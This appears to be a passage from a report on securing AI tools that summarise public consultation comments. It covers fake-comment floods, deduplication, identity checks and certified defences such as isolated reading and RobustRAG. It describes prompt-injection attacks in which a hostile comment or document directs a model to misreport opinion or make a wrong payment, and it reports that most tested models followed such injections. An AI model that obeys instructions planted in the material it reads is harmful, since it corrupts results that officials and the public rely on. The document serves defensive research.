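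The Habermas Machine applies a version of this idea. One model writes candidate statements, a second predicts how each participant would rank them, and a simulated election counts one ranking per person. Since a ranking does not record how strongly someone feels, participants gain less by exaggerating than they might if the system averaged scores. But participants have equal weight only in the count, because the predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who struggle to express their views, and a long or vivid opinion could still influence which candidate statements the first model writes. In the original experiment, the statements initially represented majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion, but gave minority views too much weight after participants had written critiques.

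Equal weights make less sense for a summary of arguments, because giving every comment equal space would leave the ambulance route with 1% of the text. A word limit would reduce the advantage of length, but it could also cut the detail that makes an expert's submission useful. The Independent Water Commission read long submissions individually, which preserved the detail but gave the organisations that sent them closer attention than most members of the public received. A city can publish the count of ticks and the list of reasons separately, so readers do not mistake one for the other. The count is still only as reliable as the city's assurance that each tick comes from a different person.

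## Flooding a consultation with submissions

Someone who sends 200 comments under 200 names can distort a summary without tricking the language model. Even if the model reads every comment correctly, the totals will count one person 200 times. In recent American cases, paid campaigns sent regulators large numbers of comments, some in the names of people who say they never wrote them. No published account of these cases mentions an AI aggregator, so they are evidence that campaigns can produce false submissions in bulk, but little evidence of how a model would handle them.

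### Counts, samples and repetition

Suppose the city receives 1,000 honest comments on closing its shopping street, 600 in favour and 400 against. One opponent adds 201 comments under invented names, making the result 601 to 600 against the closure. If *s* people support a proposal and *o* oppose it, an attacker who can only add comments needs *s* − *o* + 1 of them to reverse the majority. A smaller lead therefore takes fewer comments to reverse. At 510 to 490, 21 are enough.

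The same attack can inflate theme counts, and one comment can raise several counts at once. If each of the 201 comments mentions lost trade, parking and emergency access, all three counts rise by 201.

The number of comments that raise a theme also affects whether the city counts that theme at all. In the conventional practice that *Consult Evaluation* describes, analysts read a subset of the responses to find the common themes, then label the rest. Suppose the city's analysts draw 100 comments at random and list every theme raised in at least five of them. Sixty honest residents are worried about bus stops, and the attacker's 201 comments all repeat a rumour that the city will start charging residents to park.

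| | 1,000 honest comments | With 201 added |
|---|---|---|
| In favour / against | 600 / 400 | 600 / 601 |
| Net position | 0.2 | −0.0008 |
| Chance that opponents outnumber supporters in the sample | 1% | 46% |
| Chance that bus stops get onto the list of themes | 74% | 57% |
| Chance that the parking rumour gets onto the list | 0% | over 99.9% |

People's views on bus stops haven't changed, but the attacker's comments now take up about 17 of the 100 places in the sample. If bus stops drop off the list of themes, the model has no label for them and their final count is zero. Getting a theme onto the list takes far fewer planted comments than reversing the majority, since 85 would be enough in about 91% of samples.

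Consult generates themes from all available responses instead of a sample. But the team had to start generating themes for the disability benefits consultation before it closed, so the early responses shaped the list. A check of 200 responses per question after the closing date suggested that the themes still fitted. An attacker who knew this timetable would send the flood in the first week.

Repetition can also influence the model within a prompt. Consult's code puts 50 answers in each prompt by default, so a random shuffle would put about eight of the 201 comments into each of the 25 batches. The parking rumour would then appear in almost every batch, and the step that merges the topic lists would receive it about 25 times, as if from separate groups.

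In a single-prompt design, no code counts anything, so words such as "most" and "many" in the summary are the model's estimates from the text. Ko and colleagues' experiment with hostile peers suggests that a model gives weight to repeated claims without information on whether they are independent, though the experiment is weak evidence about summaries of opinion.

### The South Coast air-quality vote

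In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, rejected two proposed rules by 7 votes to 5. The rules would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

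GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation from February 2026, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells advocacy software and advertises it as AI-powered. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who paid for it. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the outreach went to more than half a million people in the region. If 20,000 of them each sent one message, about 4% took part.

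The volume made agency staff suspicious. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes several oddities they found. Multiple messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. The shared address does not prove forgery, because a platform that sends letters for its users may well use one address for all of them. The thank-you note suggests that somebody automated the letters carelessly, but not whether the person named had agreed to send one.

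The agency then contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about one. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch from so few replies.

The agency was right to be cautious. Three denials in five replies is 60%, which would mean 12,000 of the 20,000 emails were unauthorised. Even if the five were a random sample of all senders, the 95% confidence interval would run from 15% to 95%. They were almost certainly not a random sample, because someone who learns that a stranger's letter carries their name has more reason to reply than someone who sent one months ago and forgot about it. But a person who had forgotten might also wrongly deny sending it. If all five answers were accurate, the share of unauthorised letters among the 172 could be anything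 from 2% to 99%. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, the agency would need about 96 replies, or some 3,300 enquiries at the same reply rate, and the bias from people who do not answer would remain.

Later accounts have been less careful. A coalition of California's cities and counties told legislators that "many" people had denied knowledge of the emails and that the consultant had used AI to generate all 20,000. The headline on the reprinted investigation also calls the comments AI-generated, though the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Clevinger has since denied that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency examined language patterns and metadata and considered the emails suspect, but did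 not definitively conclude that AI had generated them. Whether the people named had agreed to the emails being sent in their names matters more to the integrity of the consultation than whether the campaign used AI.

The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said they made "a massive difference". But Klink, as a consultant, has an interest in saying so, and the board faced other pressures. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge such rules in court. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups among the opponents, and about 250 people joined the board meeting, many of them worried about costs. The result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides, and no one outside the board can tell whether the emails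 persuaded that many.

In March 2026, the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, reported that legislators wanted California's attorney general to investigate the campaign (*California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). The group also sent the request to four district attorneys. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun, and none appears to have been announced since.

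### Other borrowed names and an inflated counter

A flood can take far fewer submissions when few people usually comment. San Francisco Bay Area regulators were considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that at least 85 letters raising concerns about the rule came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Ten of the named senders told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not sent the letters. In spring 2026, the agency's staff recommended delaying the rule by one year. The oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 that quarter, but Green does not establish that this money paid for the letters.

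In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in several communities. These accounts come mostly from environmental reporters and campaigners, so they may not reflect how often other interests use the same methods.

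People flooded consultations with submissions before today's language models existed. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, attribute most of them to a bot-farm scheme, in which software submits comments automatically.

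Until recently, people could inflate the comment count on regulations.gov, the main website for comments on US federal rules, without writing extra comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone who attached a file could say it contained comments from several people and enter a number up to 999,999, which the site added to the public total. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

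Journalists had been using these totals to measure public interest. They reported about 500,000 comments on proposed changes to the rules for federal grants, but the agency had posted only 164,654. To see how common such gaps were, Marcum and Haddad compared the numbers of comments received and posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. For most rules, the two numbers were close. The largest exception was a maintenance order for a single type of aircraft, with 656,575 comments received and four posted. They could not prove that anyone had inflated the number received, but they could think of no other explanation.

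The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. Marcum and Haddad found the date by comparing archived copies of the site's code. Six days later, the agency rewrote the description of the total to make clear that it includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals, so the test proposal still shows more than a million.

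This fault would not have affected an aggregator that counts the texts it reads. But such an aggregator can make the opposite mistake and undercount, because the Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. For a rule on which waters federal law protects, the agency received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, including 47 representative letters. A model that read only the posted files would treat a letter with thousands of senders as one comment unless the operator told it how many people sent the letter.

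The Independent Water Commission and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) both used an AI aggregator and received campaign responses, but neither reported false senders. So there is no public case in which false comments are known to have changed an AI summary. One could easily arise, because officials are using AI to read more of what the public sends. California, for example, uses AI to gather feedback on how AI affects jobs.

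### What American law does with numbers

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both dealt with public comments in federal jobs, explain that the law is about the substance of distinct arguments. An engineer who finds an error in an agency's calculation can therefore matter more than 100,000 people who simply object. In principle, 201 copies of an argument the agency has already considered add nothing.

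The totals still have political effects. News reports cite them, and Marcum and Paine accept that the totals can roughly indicate support or opposition. The South Coast board is a regional body, not a federal agency, and its elected and appointed members have good reason to care how residents feel. An AI aggregator could make the numbers more prominent than the law does, because a list of themes ranked by percentage looks like a poll.

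Large totals are also becoming more common. Agencies published an average of about 46,000 comments a year on regulations.gov between 2000 and 2007, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. A few heavily contested proposals account for much of the volume, and agencies have the most reason to use an aggregator for these.

Most organised campaigns are legitimate. A union or a charity may write a letter for members who have no time to write their own, and each person who sends it still has an opinion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, describes a British service called Objector that finds possible grounds for objecting to a planning application and drafts the letter. Two residents created it after spending hundreds of hours fighting an application near their home. The service may burden planning offices, but a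 person who uses it to object to a real project is taking part as the law intends.

California has tried to write this distinction into law. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an act signed on 30 September 2026 bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. It expressly allows people to use AI for their own comments, as long as they do not send far more than an ordinary person would. The ban would probably not cover a campaign that used ordinary software to put people's names on form letters without permission, though other laws might. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, the ban would not have applied to the South Coast emails even if they had all been forged.

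The act also lets agencies use the detection tools that another California law requires large AI companies to provide. As the committee describes them, those tools identify audio, images and video, so they would be little use for emails. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering new systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. Even an accurate detector of AI text would be a poor test of legitimacy, because it would reject a disabled resident's comment if she used a chatbot to write it and accept a forged letter that a consultant typed himself.

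In June 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted a recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The recommendation covers how agencies can use technology to process such comments efficiently while keeping rulemaking transparent (ACUS, 2021). In April 2026, ACUS began looking for a consultant for a new project on processing public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). On 26 October, it published a request for comments (document 2026-21742) asking how agencies process the comments they receive.

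### Removing copies and grouping campaigns

The simplest defence against flooding is to remove duplicates. A few lines of code can find identical texts, and slightly more complex code can find texts that share most of their words. This works against copied letters, but an attacker can ask a language model for 201 different versions. "The closure will ruin local shops" and "Small businesses here won't survive if cars are banned" make a similar argument but have no words in common. CiviClick's website advertises AI help with writing custom letters instead of repetitive form letters.

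An operator can instead compare meanings. A model turns each comment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the software groups texts whose lists are close together. This would match the two sentences about shops, but it would also match comments from a shopkeeper and a customer who had never met and had the same worry. The software misses reworded copies if the threshold is strict. If it is loose, the software merges comments from honest people who agree, and their agreement is what a consultation is supposed to measure. The operator cannot distinguish reworded copies from independent agreement by the text alone.

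Even with a perfect duplicate detector, the operator should group duplicates rather than delete them, because deletion would count a thousand real people who sent the same letter as one. The operator keeps one copy of the letter for the list of themes and records how many people sent it. If the 201 comments were copies, the city could report 600 individual comments in favour and 400 against, plus one campaign letter against with 201 senders. Readers could then decide how much weight to give the campaign, and the letter would have no more influence on the list of themes than any other comment.

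Grouping standard letters under a single representative copy leaves out any paragraphs that senders added about their own lives. An operator can reduce this loss by separating the added text from the template and analysing it as its own comment. Grouping does not show whether the 201 senders are real. An attacker could also send forged copies of an opponent's letter, hoping that officials will discover the forgeries and dismiss the whole campaign.

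Not all campaign responses are copies. In the DWP consultation, people also responded through a campaign connected with a third-party website. The campaign asked them open questions, such as what losing the Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would mean for them or someone they cared for. *Consult Evaluation* analyses these responses separately from the main consultation and reports the results in an annex.

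The team measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of themes are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the first phase, two people separately reviewed the themes that Consult had assigned to 1,000 responses for each of three questions. Consult scored about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the main consultation, two reviewers scored 0.71 against each other. In the second phase, one person reviewed 500 responses per question, and Consult's score rose to about 0.86.

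The evaluators call these findings encouraging but do not explain why the score almost doubled. In the main consultation, policy experts gave feedback on the themes between the two phases, and a clearer list could have helped here too. The second reviewers may also have accepted more of Consult's suggestions, because in both phases they saw its answer before giving their own. The low agreement in the first phase suggests a problem with campaign texts in general. If two people cannot agree which themes a personal story expresses, its effect on the theme counts depends heavily on who or what labels it.

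The annex tests only whether Consult labelled the responses as people would. It does not test for false identities or examine how including the campaign responses would have changed the ranking of themes. Keeping those responses separate does make it possible to compare the rankings with and without them.

### Asking senders and checking identities

An agency could count a comment only after its sender clicks a confirmation link in an email. This would have helped the South Coast agency more than an enquiry after the vote, because unconfirmed comments would have stayed out of the total. But it would also exclude honest people who miss the email, for example because it went to their spam folder.

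Confirming submissions by email works best against attackers who use real people's names and email addresses, because those people receive the email and can object. But an attacker who invents 201 people and opens a mailbox for each can confirm all 201 submissions. Since few real people reply, the check could make the invented senders look more reliable than the real ones.

A stronger approach is to check who the sender is. The South Coast agency is considering a secure comment portal and a requirement for human verification of every submission. Planning experts interviewed by *Planning Magazine* suggest lighter checks, such as asking for a postcode or, in a consultation on bike lanes, whether the person cycles regularly. These questions take little effort for honest people or attackers to answer, because anyone can look up a local postcode. They are useful mainly for finding careless campaigns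 and comments sent to the wrong place.

A government login or a scan of an identity document is much harder to fake in large numbers, but requiring one shuts people out. Online commenting has made it easier for carers, shift workers and people with disabilities to take part, and some of them would give up if asked for documents. Others have no suitable document, or have good reasons to withhold their name, like a tenant who criticises a landlord or an employee who reports an unsafe practice. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that opposed the California bill, pointed out that the state's open-meetings law lets people comment under an alias, without giving a name or address.

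Storing the data creates a further risk, because a leak from an identity database could reveal people's addresses and what thousands of them think about a contested policy. Officials could also misuse the check. The First Amendment Coalition, which defends press freedom and open government, feared that an agency might label an inconvenient commenter an AI and leave the comment out of the record.

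### Proving personhood without a name

Cryptography offers a partial way round this conflict. A personhood credential lets someone prove that they are a real person, and that they have not already taken part, without revealing which person they are. In one possible design, an issuer such as a passport office checks that the applicant exists and has no credential yet. The applicant's phone generates a secret number *s*, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it. When the person comments on consultation *c*, the phone computes a tag:

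*t* = *H*(*s*, *c*)

Here *H* is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag comes from some certified secret but does not reveal which one. If the same person comments twice on the street closure, both comments carry the same tag, and the city can count them as one person. The person's tag is different in another consultation, so nobody can use the tags to link their comments across consultations.

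With such a system, the opponent would need 201 credentials instead of 201 invented people. That is a real obstacle, but people can sell or lend their credentials, and a well-funded campaign could buy them. A corrupt issuer could create credentials for people who do not exist. If there are several issuers and they do not compare records, one person may obtain more than one credential. The system also excludes anyone the issuer cannot verify, and people who lose their phone need a replacement credential that does not give them a second vote.

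A credential also does not establish that its holder lives in the city, wrote the comment or believes it. The city could ask the issuer to certify residence as well, but each added fact reduces the number of people the holder could be. Anonymity is already incomplete, because a comment's wording or the sender's internet address may reveal who wrote it.

Whether any of this is worth doing depends on what the city wants from the comments. If it wants arguments, it can leave the consultation open to everyone, group the copies and skip the identity checks, because an argument is no weaker when its author is anonymous. Eyewitness claims are an exception, because fifty reports of near-accidents at a junction are much stronger evidence than one, unless the same person wrote them all. The city would need to contact some of the witnesses before relying on the number.

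If a city wants to measure public opinion, identity checks solve only part of the problem. People with strong views are more likely to comment, so even if every commenter is a real resident who wrote once, a view expressed in 60% of comments may not be held by 60% of residents. A voting rule that guarantees each group a share of the output in proportion to its size would not correct this, and it would also give invented people a share. A survey of randomly chosen residents is usually a better measure, and it is much harder to flood because the city chooses whom to ask. If a survey is too expensive, the city can make verification optional and publish separate counts for verified and unverified comments, while reading the arguments in both.

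## Guarantees from reading each submission separately

Identity checks can limit how many submissions one actor gets into a consultation, but a single hostile text may be enough to hijack a prompt that contains many submissions. An operator can prevent this by having the model read each submission in its own prompt and combining the results with a fixed rule in ordinary code. A hostile text can then corrupt only its own entry, even if the model follows every instruction in it. This method, called isolated reading, allows a certified bound, which is a proof that no attack using at most *k* submissions can change a stated property of the output. Such bounds are useful for counts of fixed labels but much less so for the prose of a summary, where the operator must choose between blocking invented themes and keeping rare ones.

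### One text, one entry

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies isolated reading to product reviews. A model reads each review alone and marks which of a fixed set of categories it fits, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and a program adds up the marks. An attacker can write a review that gets marked for every category, but could get the same result with an ordinary glowing review. The malicious text has no effect on how the model reads the other reviews.

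For the street closure, the model would receive one comment at a time and return "support", "oppose" or "unclear", and the code would record any other output as "unclear". If one comment tells the model to report that most residents reject the closure, the instruction can change only that comment's label, because the prompt contains no other residents' comments. The rule that combines the entries can be a count, a median or a proportional voting rule, and counts are the easiest to analyse.

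### How many attacks a majority can survive

Score each label as +1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for unclear, and let *M* be the sum of all the scores. *M* is the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. Replacing one submission can change its score by at most 2, from +1 to −1. Adding one changes the sum by at most 1. If *M*′ is the sum after an attack, then:

- with *k* replacements, |*M*′ − *M*| ≤ 2*k*
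- with *k* additions, |*M*′ − *M*| ≤ *k*

A majority in favour is therefore safe against *k* replacements if *M* > 2*k*, and against *k* additions if *M* > *k*. An attacker normally adds submissions in an open consultation, whereas in a group with a fixed membership, a hostile member replaces an honest one.

Suppose the city receives 100 comments, with 60 in favour of the closure, 35 against and 5 unclear, so *M* = 25. Replacing 12 supporting comments with opposing ones leaves supporters ahead by 48 to 47, and a thirteenth replacement reverses the result. Adding 24 opposing comments instead leaves supporters ahead by 60 to 59, and a twenty-fifth produces a tie.

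Ties matter because an attacker may know how the system breaks them. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found this flaw in their own voting system for AI agents. Honest agents had voted five to three that the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Two hostile agents then tied the vote at 5–5 by voting that the evidence supported the claim, and they won under the published tie-break rule. The fix was to require a lead of at least one vote.

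The bound rests on three assumptions. No submission's text may appear in the prompt used to label another. Honest submissions must get the same labels with and without the attack, so the model has to give repeatable answers. And the attacker must control at most *k* submissions. The bound holds even if the model follows injected instructions or mislabels honest texts. But if the model labels 30 supporters as opponents, the bound only limits how far an attack can move a count that was already wrong.

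An official sees only the count after any attack, but can apply the bound in reverse. If that count is 60 to 35 and at most 12 comments have replaced honest ones, the honest count had the same winner. An attack makes the winner harder to confirm because it narrows the visible margin. Seven replacements could turn an honest 60 to 35 into 53 to 42. The official then couldn't be certain of the winner, because the margin is 11 and seven replacements can shift it by 14. To be sure of the winner even during an attack, the official needs an honest margin above 4*k*. An honest count of 60 to 35 meets that condition for at most six replacements.

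### Why grouping weakens the bound

Reading 100 comments separately takes 100 prompts, so an operator may prefer to put ten in each prompt and ask for one verdict per group. Each hostile comment may then control the verdict of its whole group, and so reverse one of only ten votes.

| How the model reads the 100 comments | Votes for and against | Safe replacements | Safe additions |
|---|---|---|---|
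| One at a time | 60 to 35 | 12 | 24 |
| Ten groups that all favour the closure | 10 to 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ten groups that disagree | 8 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All in one prompt | 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping makes adding a comment as harmful as replacing one, because a new comment can turn an existing group's vote from "support" to "oppose". The grouped figures also assume that an attack does not move honest comments between groups. If the software fills groups in file order, one comment inserted near the top shifts all the comments after it and changes every later group. The software can avoid this by assigning each comment to a random group on arrival and never moving it.

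Asking for a separate label for each comment in a shared prompt doesn't restore the bound. If the city labelled opinions in batches of 20, as ThemeFinder does for themes by default, an average prompt would hold 12 supporters, 7 opponents and 1 unclear comment. A hostile text that controlled every label in its prompt could have all 20 labelled as opponents, making the total 48 to 48. An operator can restore the bound by setting the batch size to one, but every prompt must then repeat the instructions and the list of themes.

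### RobustRAG and free-text answers

The method comes from research on systems that look up passages, for instance through a web search, and have a model answer a question from them. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* and describe it as the first defence of this kind with certified bounds. They assume an attacker who can put any text into a limited number of the retrieved passages and who knows the model, the question and every detail of the defence.

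Multiple-choice questions need only the vote described above. Free-text answers are harder to combine because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG has two ways to combine free-text answers.

**Keyword aggregation.** The model answers the question from each passage separately, or returns "I don't know". Code extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops keywords whose counts are below a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from an alphabetical list of the remaining keywords, without access to the passages.

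Suppose there are ten passages, one of them hostile, and the threshold is two. "Everest" appears in six honest answers, so it always stays. "Fuji" appears in no honest answer, so the hostile passage cannot bring it up to the threshold. "Himalayas" appears in one honest answer, so the attacker decides whether it stays by repeating it or leaving it out. To certify a result, a program runs the final step with every combination of such borderline keywords and records the worst score. If there are more than about 15 borderline keywords, the program records a score of zero instead.

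In **decoding aggregation**, the model builds one answer token by token. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token from each passage separately, and code adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the system uses it. Otherwise, the system uses the token that the model would choose without any passages. Since no probability exceeds 1, *k* hostile passages can add at most *k* to any token's total. If the honest passages give "Everest" a total of 6 and "Fuji" a total of 1.5, one hostile passage can raise "Fuji" only to 2.5. The certification program follows every answer that the attacker could cause, and records a score of zero if the attacker could insert a token of their choice at any step.

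Both theorems assume a limit on the number of hostile passages and a model that always gives the same output for the same input. They guarantee a minimum score for the answer, so the program needs a correct answer to compare against. Decoding aggregation also needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers of closed models do not supply.

The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with one hostile passage in ten. The question-answering figures are the percentages of questions from the same collection answered correctly. A language model graded the biographies from 0 to 100. The last column gives the accuracy or average score guaranteed whatever the attacker writes.

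| Task and method | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, majority vote | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| Short answers, keywords | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Short answers, decoding | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| Biographies, keywords | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies, decoding | 71.8 | 70.6 | 38.8 (estimated) |

Moving from multiple choice to short answers cut guaranteed accuracy by half or more, although accuracy without an attack fell much less. This is a reason for an aggregator to use fixed labels rather than free text. The guaranteed figures are minimums, and real attacks did less damage than they allow for. Under a prompt injection, the keyword method answered 64% of the short-answer questions correctly, compared with 1% for the ordinary system.

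Replacing a passage was again more harmful than adding one. With Mistral 7B, another small open model, the guaranteed accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 71% when the attacker could add a passage that displaced the lowest-ranked one, and 59% when the attacker could replace any passage. Without an attack, decoding had lowered Mistral's accuracy on short answers by seven percentage points. Putting passages in groups of three removed that loss but lowered the guaranteed accuracy. Reading ten passages separately took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as reading them in one prompt, rather than ten times, because each prompt was much shorter.

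The loss in quality can be larger with stronger models. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tested the keyword method on GPT-4o-mini without an attack. Accuracy on short answers fell from 77% to 71% in one collection and from 66.6% to 60.4% in another, and the score for biographies fell from 81 to 61.2. They attribute such losses to the information the method discards when it reduces answers to keywords.

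### Why later methods do not suit consultations

Shen and colleagues avoid most of this loss by using isolated reading only to choose which passages to trust. The model answers from each passage separately, and a second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked passages if sets tie, and gives the full text of that set to the first model. With this method, GPT-4o-mini's biographies scored 80.1 without an attack and at least 77.9 with one injected passage. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and it assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are hostile, the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, and there are enough passages.

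This method would do serious harm in a consultation, because honest residents contradict one another. The largest consistent set would tend to be the majority's comments, and the system would delete the comments from the 35 opponents of the closure as if they were attacks. A hostile comment that agreed with the majority would remain in the set, and its full text would enter the shared prompt.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far hostile passages can move the combined meaning of the retrieved text, measured as an angle between embeddings. The proof requires more than half of the possible combinations of passages to be free of hostile text. If ten passages are taken in pairs, two can be hostile, since 28 of the 45 pairs remain clean, but three cannot, since only 21 do. A theme that matters to a council could still be lost even if the angle changes only slightly.

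Filtering free text by similarity can also fail because honest texts vary too much. When Xu and colleagues had AI agents explain their verdicts, the honest explanations differed so much that most of the disguised attacks fell within their range. A filter strict enough to exclude the attacks would also have excluded many honest agents. A tighter output format made the honest outputs about twenty times more alike, and attacks then stood out. Reading each submission separately and taking a loose vote also gives only partial protection. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a vote that grouped similar answers lowered an attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten. To get a guarantee, an operator also has to check that the vote's margin exceeds what the attacker could change.

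### A vote that held when models followed the injection

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested isolated reading on recent models. An AI agent had to make a payment using the payee, account and amount from five documents, one of which contained an injection. In one set-up, the model read all five together and proposed a payment. In the other, it read each document separately, and code compared the extracted values. The table gives the results, in per cent, for each model's 54 attacked payments.

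| Model | Followed the injection when reading the corrupted document alone | Wrong payment, all documents together | Wrong payment, separate reading and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 72 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Four of the five models followed the injection every time they read the corrupted document alone, but the vote never approved a wrong payment. The rule accepts a value if at most *k* of the *N* sources disagree with it and no other value meets that condition. Honest sources all report the true value, so if at most *k* sources are corrupted, the true value gets at least *N* − *k* votes and a false value gets at most *k*. If *N* > 2*k*, only the true value can reach *N* − *k*. With five documents and one attacker, the threshold is four votes. If no value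 qualifies, the system refers the payment to a person.

The drawback was an occasional needless referral. Without an attack, this happened in 3.8% of payments with Opus 4.8 and never with the other four models. The version with three documents required all three to agree, so an attack that changed one value caused a referral instead of a correct payment.

The condition *N* > 2*k* is the margin rule for replacements when all honest sources agree. Honest sources normally agree about an invoice, but they rarely do in a consultation. Pandey and colleagues can treat a dissenting document as a sign of corruption or error, but a city cannot assume the same of a dissenting resident. The city has to rely on the actual margin, which is usually much smaller than the number of comments.

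The guarantee also depends on four assumptions:

- An attacker cannot forge a document from a source they do not control.
- A trusted identifier ties every document to the right transaction.
- For facts that only one source supplies, such as the payee's account, there is a trusted record outside the attacker's reach.
- The model extracts the right value from every document that the attacker has not touched.

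Pandey and colleagues tested the last assumption on 654 readings of honest documents in each of six set-ups. No reading produced the attacker's value, and no two honest documents in the same case produced the same wrong value. Models sometimes rewrote a name's Cyrillic letters in Latin script, which made the code treat one name as two and led to some needless referrals.

The number *k* counts actors, not documents, because one compromised source can issue many records. Pandey and colleagues examined 450 software packages and looked for independent evidence of each one's origin. About 16% seemed to have three witnesses, but two of the three always depended on the code-hosting site GitHub, so no package had more than two independent witnesses. In a consultation, 20 comments from one person likewise use up 20 of the submissions the bound allows for, however different they look.

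### Why a panel of models is weaker

Reading each submission separately limits a hostile text to one vote. But when a panel of models votes on each submission, as in the Department for Transport's tool CAT, every model on the panel reads the hostile text. If the five models in the payment experiment had formed a panel and read only the corrupted document, the attacker would have won by four votes to one.

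Guarantees for panels assume that an attacker controls fewer than half the members. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves that this limit is unavoidable without further assumptions, because a corrupted majority can imitate any result. A single text can violate the assumption if every member reads it.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes without an attack. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared the results with the majority view of 100 people. If *φ* is the average correlation between two models' errors, *m* models are worth about

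*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

A panel of different models still helps. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked models that grade other models' answers. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. Attacks developed on one open model worked on another in up to 62.6% of cases. The committee's 19.3% was measured against particular attacks, and a better attack could raise it. An operator can combine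 the two methods by having a panel label each submission separately. The panel makes a wrong label less likely, and if the panel fails, separate reading still limits the damage to one entry.

### Invented themes and rare views

The same reasoning applies to themes if the list is fixed before the model reads the submissions. If the model reads each submission in isolation and marks each theme at most once per submission, *k* added submissions can raise a theme's count, or change the gap between two themes, by at most *k*. Replacing *k* submissions can change the gap by at most 2*k*. Close rankings therefore get little protection. In the water consultation's question about priorities, fourth and fifth place were between one and six answers apart, so at best the order could survive five additions.

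The city can keep out invented themes by reporting only those that more than *k* submissions express, where *k* is the number of hostile submissions it wants protection against. For example, if there are 1,000 honest comments and the city wants protection against 20 hostile ones, it would report only themes that appear in at least 21 comments.

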